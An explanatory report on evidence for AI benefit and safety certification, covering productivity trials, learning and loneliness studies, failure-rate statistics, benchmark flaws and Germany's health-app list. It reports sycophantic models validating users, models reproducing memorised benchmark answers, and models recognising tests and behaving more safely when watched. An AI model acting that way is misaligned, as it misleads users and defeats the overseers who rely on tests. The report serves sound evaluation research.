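Earlier trials had mostly found gains, but often with weaker measures. In one that Becker and colleagues describe, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, an artificial task that probably resembled the model's training data. Others counted lines of code or proposed changes, which can rise when the code is wordier or people split their work into smaller pieces. The METR developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the number of tasks. The trial's main limits are its small number of developers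 and its unusual setting, in which experts worked on code they already knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI helping other programmers, or later models speeding up these same ones.

Later models may well have sped developers up. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought that developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster, because the experiment had become hard to run.

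The study was hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

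Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving, even if it randomly assigns which tasks are done with AI. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning whole developers rather than individual tasks to work with or without AI, though it expects that last design to deter even more AI enthusiasts. Certifiers would face the same difficulty with any popular product, because certifying a benefit requires comparing use of the product with going without it, and people who depend on a product are reluctant to give it up for a study.

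Even an accurate measure of time saved may not show how much more software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Because they could not assign AI tools at random, they matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what happened next. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

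| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, where 1 is no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could advertise a seventeenfold increase or a 30% increase from the same data. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. People still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution, which is close to zero when one input cannot replace another. The researchers' estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort on everything after it, both equal to 1 before AI. Output is then

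Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26%, to the cube root of 2.

The researchers then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

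Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, some of the increase may come from developers who were about to become busier anyway. The researchers checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely. Quartz (2026) notes that the study does not cover companies' internal software, and that code written today may be released months later. The 30% rise in releases may therefore be an underestimate. Even as measured, the gain is substantial and is evidence against the view that AI coding tools only produce clutter.

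Quality is harder to see in such data. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers got more done, but time spent reviewing their work, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than their output.

### Practice scores and exam scores

A trial in a school gives a particularly clear example of a convenient measure that suggests a benefit when the real effect is harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high school students access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while they practiced math. According to PsyPost, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in the fall of 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions. One group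 used a plain chat window much like ChatGPT, another used a tutor version with instructions the researchers had written to protect learning, and a control group had no AI.

Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, apparently because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm.

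A certifier that looked only at practice scores would have approved both versions and been wrong about the plain one. But which outcome to measure depends on the goal. A bookkeeper who will always have software may reasonably care more about the score with AI than the score without it. A school usually wants the student to learn the math, so the unaided exam is the better measure.

The trial covered one school and a few weeks of one subject. GPT-4 is now an old model, but better models may not change the result. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pooled many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 beats its predecessor on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests that most coursework did not need the newer model's extra abilities. FutureEd describes the June 2026 working paper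 *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that learning requires.

Other experiments have found benefits, mostly when the AI could not simply do the work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, from 2024, reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of math. People who got ChatGPT-written help improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those who got none. Help written by human tutors produced slightly smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, found that an AI mentor designed to ask about strategy and never supply answers could help them manage their own learning. The same model can evidently help or harm depending on how a company sets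 it up, so a certificate for the model alone would be of little use to a school.

### Chatting and loneliness

Companies that sell companion chatbots often measure success by how long people spend chatting. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared usage time with questionnaire answers about loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to chat with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

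People who chatted longer ended the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they spent less time with others. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chat but not how long it lasted. They accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

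Some effects of the assigned versions are also hard to interpret. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed. But the expressive voice led people to chat longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text. If longer chats increase loneliness, comparing people with equal chat time leaves out part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the whole effect, including any extra use it causes.

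Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did contact with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study that avoids this problem by assigning people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. Fang and colleagues' participants were also light users, averaging just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. We can therefore learn very little from their results about the retired man who talks to his chatbot for two hours every evening.

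### Why users' approval is a poor guide

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, a month after that study appeared, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users' approval had contributed to the problem twice. OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give to answers, and in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback. Approval then influenced the decision to release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's evaluations missed the fault and some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests. In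 an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users, usually assigned at random, and compares their reactions. This is a form of randomised trial, and there is no reason to think it was wrong about what users liked, but what users liked was the wrong outcome to measure.

Sycophancy has appeared in models from several companies, not just in one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

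In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version to side with the user and another not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

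Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants and finding that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The experiments measured what participants intended, not whether they later apologized. A Reddit forum is also a questionable authority on who is at fault, and as the researchers acknowledge, its judgments probably reflect American norms. Neither limitation does much to justify relying on user ratings, because participants preferred the sycophantic version without knowing how it had affected their judgment.

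Approval is better evidence when users can check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe will know within the hour whether it worked. If the health chatbot tells a parent "you were right to wait", the parent will probably give the answer five stars and may never find out that waiting was a mistake.

### A nutrition label and a panel of users

ImpactBench is one attempt to do better than capability scores and ratings. It is a public benchmark from MIT, the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes its launch in October 2026. The project combines 809 measures of behavior from 26 existing benchmarks. Some count bad behavior, such as sycophancy, and the others count good behavior, such as helping users think for themselves. An AI playing a user talks to the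 model, pushes back and escalates, to see whether good behavior lasts. The team summarizes each model's results in a one-page "AI Nutrition Label" and publishes the conversations behind it.

Ten models took part in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per model for each measure. They showed the desired behavior in 69% of the tests for benefits, but avoided the undesired behavior in only 53% of the tests for harms. On harms to learning, the pass rate was 16.3%. In one conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a stressed student for ideas, then wrote the finished essay a few turns later. The plain chatbot did much the same for the Turkish students in 2023, so the problem persists in newer models. The gap between the best and worst models was nearly 39 points on the tests for harms, compared with about 16 on the tests for benefits. On one measure of emotional dependence, the models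 did worse with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults.

The label grades what models do, and its makers state that it does not measure long-term effects on people. Similarly, a food label lists the salt, but the evidence that salt raises blood pressure comes from separate studies of people. Such evidence exists for some of ImpactBench's measures. Cheng and colleagues' experiments link sycophancy to unrepaired quarrels, and Bastani and colleagues' trial links an unrestricted chatbot to lower exam grades. Comparable trials probably don't exist for most of the other 800 or so measures. The use of simulated users is another weakness, because simulated patients in the medical study predicted real people's behavior poorly. ImpactBench seems useful for comparing models and spotting recurring problems in their behavior, but a good label would not support a claim that users end up better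 off.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes to study people directly, through a project at Virginia State University called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). People differ in how they phrase questions, interpret answers and give up. Schwartz and Waters call this variety "user entropy" and want to measure it, arguing that existing tests treat it as noise to remove. In FRAME's planned "testing sandbox", thousands of people would work through realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems while software logged what they did. Participants would report where they got confused, ignored an answer or went back to their old method. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people, and the difference between the two would show how much a scripted test misses.

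A "metrics hub" would use the records to publish regular indicators, such as how often people had to redo work, how well a system served speakers of different dialects, and who had to work harder to get the same result. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a transport company deciding which steps in routing and customer notices AI can handle alone and which still need a dispatcher.

FRAME is still a proposal and has no results yet. Its design would probably have caught the failure in the medical study, where models did well alone and badly with users. But it relies partly on people's own accounts, which can be mistaken, as when the METR developers sincerely reported a 20% time saving although they had lost time. The activity logs should correct some of these errors. For safety, the sandbox would also replace high-stakes situations with milder ones, so the health company could watch parents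 deal with an invented fever but not a real one.

More importantly, the proposal does not call for a comparison group without AI. FRAME could show that parents found the chatbot confusing, or that they ignored its advice to call a doctor, and the company could fix both problems before release. To learn whether children were better off with the chatbot, the company would have to follow families who had it and comparable families who did not.

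## What testing before release can and cannot show

The health company could try to collect both kinds of evidence before release. It could run a huge number of test conversations to look for dangerous answers, and a randomised trial to find out whether families do better with the chatbot than without it. Both are possible in principle, but they require more conversations and more families than most people would guess.

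### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

Suppose the chatbot gets through 1,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

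(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. After 1,000 clean conversations, the health company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 conversations in 1,000 go dangerously wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million do, it would need 3 million clean conversations.

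The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation for estimating risk from test results. The table assumes 100 million conversations a day.

| Clean test conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
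|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The largest chatbots already have that many users, though a small company never will. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT's messages are about health care, which would be about 125 million a day.

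The test is also hard to pass. If the limit is one failure in a million conversations, a chatbot that fails once in 10 million is ten times safer than required, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3 million test conversations. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 4.7 million conversations in total with no second failure.

Someone also has to notice the failures. A doctor who spent one minute on each of 3 million answers would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. The company would probably use another language model to grade the answers, and if that model missed half of the dangerous ones, a test that found none would support a bound of only 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a trial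 reports none.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes one such method, using a small model that a developer had trained to write a secure check of secret codes. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, so those runs could not show whether the training had helped. Direct testing took a few hundred thousand runs to settle the question. The researchers instead reverse the training's effect on the model's word probabilities and continue in that direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000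 with around 1,000 graded runs.

A factor of three is good enough for many decisions. But the tester needs the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, and a company that rents its model through an API may not have them. The method estimates how often a known failure occurs on a given prompt, so it cannot find a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Why the test questions have to resemble real ones

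The rule of three holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations people will actually have. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is about a baby under three months old, and the chatbot mishandles 1% of those. The real failure rate is then 10 in a million. If the company tests only questions about older children and adults, it could run 3 million or 3 billion conversations without seeing this failure, and the formula would give a reassuring bound each time.

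*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how concentrated failures can be. The researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each of a set of simple math word problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. An open-weight OpenAI model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls, then wrote that 2/7 of 84 is 12 (it is 24). About 82% of the model's failures on this problem came from versions with the fraction 2/7. A tester who happened to leave out that fraction would have measured about a fifth of the true failure rate.

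Kim and colleagues use this pattern to reduce the number of test runs they need. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary runs. They instead learn which inputs cause trouble, test those more often and correct for the imbalance afterwards, which in the best case cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. This works because they can list every version of the problem and know how often each should occur, but nobody can write such a list for parents' messages. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) make a similar objection to relying on training for safety, because what counts as safe behavior depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no developer can list these in advance.

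Without a list of what users will ask, developers can test a system on past conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small tests to very large numbers of queries, suggests building test sets from earlier use or from a small beta test. Its forecasts account for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in what people ask. A new product has no earlier use, and the people who volunteer for a beta test may differ from those who later use the chatbot.

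What people ask also changes with the time of day and the season. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of one in ten conversations overall, but about one in eight around 5 and 6 a.m., and questions about schoolwork rose and fell with the school calendar. Testers can correct for the hour and the month, but the effect of the certificate itself is harder to correct for, since parents who see that a chatbot is certified may bring it more serious problems.

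### How many people it takes to show a small benefit

Testers can count failures one by one, but they can usually detect a benefit only by comparing the averages of two groups. Statisticians describe the size of the benefit by d, the difference between those averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If parents' scores on a 100-point well-being scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average gain of 2 points is d = 0.1.

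The usual requirement is that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and only a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

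| Effect (d) | People per group | People per group to show it in 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 1,260 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 7,850 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

The last column applies if the certifier wants the same certainty about a subgroup, such as parents of babies, who make up 5% of users. A trial that recruits from all users needs 20 times as many people to include enough of these parents. The company could recruit only parents of babies, but it would have to know in advance which groups to worry about and run a separate trial for each.

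An effect of 0.1 is small for one person but could matter a great deal across millions. Most of the trials described so far could easily have missed it. The British study of medical chatbots had about 325 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 or more.

Real trials need still more people, because participants do not always follow their assignments. If half of the families without the health chatbot asked another chatbot that was just as good, the measured effect would shrink from 0.1 to 0.05, and the trial would need 6,280 people per group. This seems likely, because so many people already use AI for health questions.

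Serious harms are even harder to detect because they are rare. If late diagnoses rose from 1 in 1,000 families to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 families per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A developer can run millions of automated conversations overnight but cannot simulate a child's recovery, so evidence about benefit is nearly always more limited and more expensive to collect.

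### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem try to turn this kind of statistics into a regulatory procedure. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They argue that AI laws require companies to keep risk acceptable but never give a number for acceptable risk.

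In the first stage of the procedure, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of variation the system must withstand, ε. For a camera, ε might cover glare and scratches on the lens. In the second stage, the developer tests whether the failure rate within that range is below δ. The developer needs only the system's outputs for this test and can repeat it after every update.

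The test uses a method called RoMA, which begins with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The tester makes many slightly altered copies and records, for each one, the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong label, even if it never did in the test. This makes the method useful when failures are too rare to count, as *RoMA* (2021) explains. If the scores do not fit the curve, the tester can transform them mathematically and try again. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

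Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three hazards (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise), weighting each by how often a car encounters it. The example is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate, so it shows what a certificate would look like but not that any braking system could qualify for one.

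It would be very difficult to earn. For the margin of error, the procedure relies on Hoeffding's inequality, by which a margin of t with a chance α of being wrong takes

n = ln(1/α)/(2t²)

samples. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion photographs a second would need 73 years. Simply counting failures would take about 4.6 billion clean photographs, because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

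A bell curve makes it possible to estimate the failure rate without observing failures, but only by assuming that the curve fits far from the mean. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while 10,000 samples rarely reach beyond four. Checking those samples can confirm that the middle of the curve fits, but it gives almost no evidence about the far end, where the failures are. RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations on small aviation networks by less than 1%. If that means one percentage point, the error could be as large as ten million times δ.

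The guarantee also assumes that the samples represent the whole permitted range. If they miss a narrow region of failures, the system could look safer than it is. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that range or deliberate attacks. The mathematics also requires the scores to fit a bell curve, which is a particular problem for language. When researchers added random typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, although the estimates were still close to the truth (94.44% against 94.61% in one case). Levy and Perl suggest using a different kind of variation, such as replacing words with near-synonyms, because the scores then usually fit the curve. But the resulting guarantee would not cover the typing errors that users make.

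The first stage is worth keeping even if RoMA is not, because setting a public limit on failures before the test would make any later result much easier to dispute or confirm. The second stage suits narrow questions, such as whether the health chatbot gives the same dose when a parent misspells the name of a medicine. The company could answer that by counting how often the dose changes, without fitting a curve, but it would still need a pharmacist to say whether the dose was right.

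### A product that changes during the trial

All of these calculations treat the chatbot as fixed, but the model behind it may be replaced after only a few months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the document of test results that accompanied the model, is dated June 9, 2026. By early September, Anthropic had released the model's successor, Fable 5.1. In the document for Fable 5.1, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

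A year-long trial of the health chatbot might take three months to recruit families, twelve to follow them and three to analyze the results. A developer that replaced the model every three months would wait a year and a half to learn whether a model by then five or six versions old had helped the families. A four-week trial would fit within the life of one version, but it could not show the effects of a year of use.

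The product can change in other ways while keeping its name. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant was the default model for free ChatGPT users, and OpenAI said it did about as well as the company's best models on OpenAI's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that eligible American users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. A chatbot that can read a child's medical record may give better advice, or may put too much weight on an old diagnosis, and tests run without the record would not show which.

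A product may use more than one model to answer requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards on Fable 5 could pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its benchmarks, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks. Testers who used the API could get a refusal instead, unless they turned the fallback on. To measure Fable 5 alone, some testers scored refusals as failures, while others included the older model's answers to measure what a customer would get. Both choices are reasonable, but a certificate would have to state which one it used.

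A certificate may not cover new uses of a system, even if the software has not changed. If parents who trusted the chatbot about fevers began asking it how to adjust a diabetic child's insulin, the evidence about fevers would not cover those questions.

A certifier could require the company to freeze the tested version. The evidence would still apply, but users would have to keep using an older model, with faults the company may have fixed in newer versions. Or the certifier could accept the old trial along with a shorter test showing that the new version behaves similarly. Medical-device regulators can agree to some changes in advance, and the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Relying on a shorter test is sensible when it covers whatever caused the benefit. But OpenAI's short tests in April 2025 missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, so a new version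 can look similar on the usual measures and still treat people differently.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Another weakness of short tests is that developers see the results and try to improve them. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for about 18 months, is the best-documented example of the problems this can cause.

SWE-bench Verified contained 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model received the description of a fault and the project's code, and wrote a fix. It passed if the fix got through automatic checks that the model could not see. OpenAI had created the test in 2024 to remove errors from an earlier version, and three software developers had reviewed each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test,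 and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI gave two reasons. One was that the checks were often wrong. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a fix had to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other checks tested for fixes to bugs that the model had not been told about.

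The other reason was that some of the answers were already in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

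The two faults interact. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a developer could gain more from a model that had memorized the answers than from one that programmed better. OpenAI noticed the leak in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes.

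OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before the recommendation. OpenAI later audited that test too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, less than five months after the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

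OpenAI competes in these rankings, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But it published examples of the faults, which anyone can check, and its findings make its own earlier scores look worse too. The models have made real progress in programming, but the scores had become a poor measure of how much.

Even when a test's questions are sound, developers have some choice over the testing conditions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out problems that do not run properly is common and probably makes little difference. But when Epoch AI gave the same models better tools and higher limits, their scores rose significantly.

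Choosing which result to publish can also raise a score. A developer might have ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and test each on a different random set of 500 questions. The scores would differ by chance, and the highest would on average be nearly 3 percentage points too high. A certifier can prevent this by making the developer name the version and the test beforehand.

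Leaks are harder to prevent. A certifier could keep the questions secret and write new ones for each applicant, at considerable cost. Nobody outside could then check the answer key, and both audits found errors in keys that experts had already reviewed or that other companies had relied on. Publishing each set of questions after using it once might be a workable compromise. Companies would also be under more pressure to score well than they were on SWE-bench Verified, because a certificate they needed to sell a product would be worth much more than the good publicity a high score brought there.

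### When a model recognizes the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can occur even if the questions have not leaked, since an artificial scenario may be enough to reveal the test.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, sorted transcripts into the two groups. Given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That autumn, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios, such as opportunities for blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to represent behavior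 in real situations of that kind.

A model may also recognize a test without writing that it has. Researchers look for this by examining the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports signs that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed such signs only in the internal activity, while the model wrote about being tested in just over 1%. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 recognized tests in writing significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. It also found that the effect on the model's behavior had so far been modest.

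The most recent figures are more encouraging about the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except on tests of whether users could trick it into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it failed to recognize a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it treats the scenario as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. The evidence so far leans toward the first. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, and that adding or removing such remarks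 in a model's reasoning changes how often it takes covert actions. However, the effect varies between models, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is probably several loosely related things rather than one property.

The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate in the worst case. Let r be the share of test conversations that the model recognizes, and assume that it never fails in those. Only the other (1 − r) × n conversations are then evidence about real use, so the bound becomes

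p ≈ 3/((1 − r) × n).

If r, the share of test conversations the model recognizes as tests, is 29%, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.2/n, and a tester can offset this by running more conversations. If r is 99%, the bound is 300/n, so even 3 million conversations without a failure give a bound of only one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of tests is enough. The formula also assumes that the recognized conversations are no more dangerous than the rest. This is doubtful, because staged emergencies are both the most likely to cause serious failures and the easiest to recognize.

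The chatbot's ability to recognize tests is probably a minor problem for the health company's routine tests. A question about a fever looks much the same whether a parent or a tester typed it, so the chatbot has little reason to treat the two differently. Recognition is a greater concern in tests with an invented suicidal teenager or a user trying to obtain a fatal dose. The company could make these tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations, with the users' permission, but it will have few such conversations until the chatbot is released.

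## Proving benefit in medicine

Because evidence is scarce before release, Germany lets some health apps into use while their makers gather proof that patients benefit. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe a listed app, called a DiGA after the German for "digital health application", and public health insurance pays for it. Listing is probably the closest thing to a working benefit certificate for software, but it determines whether insurers pay, and a company can sell a health app without it.

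According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), the list held 62 apps in early October 2026, 50 of them permanently. The other 12 had provisional listings. Thirty of the 62 were for mental health. The regulator had removed 16 apps by the end of 2025 and removed another in January 2026.

Most of these apps are not generative AI. In *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025) reviewed the studies behind 21 of them and found that the typical app is a self-guided course based on cognitive behavioral therapy, with exercises, texts and videos. Some apps imitate a dialogue by adapting their content to the user's answers. The last study ended in February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so the studies contain no evidence about chatbots like it.

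### How an app gets onto the German list

The maker first needs a CE mark, which shows that the app meets the EU's rules for medical devices. Those rules sort devices into classes by risk. The scheme at first covered only the two lowest classes, I and IIa, but now also covers some devices in the next class, IIb.

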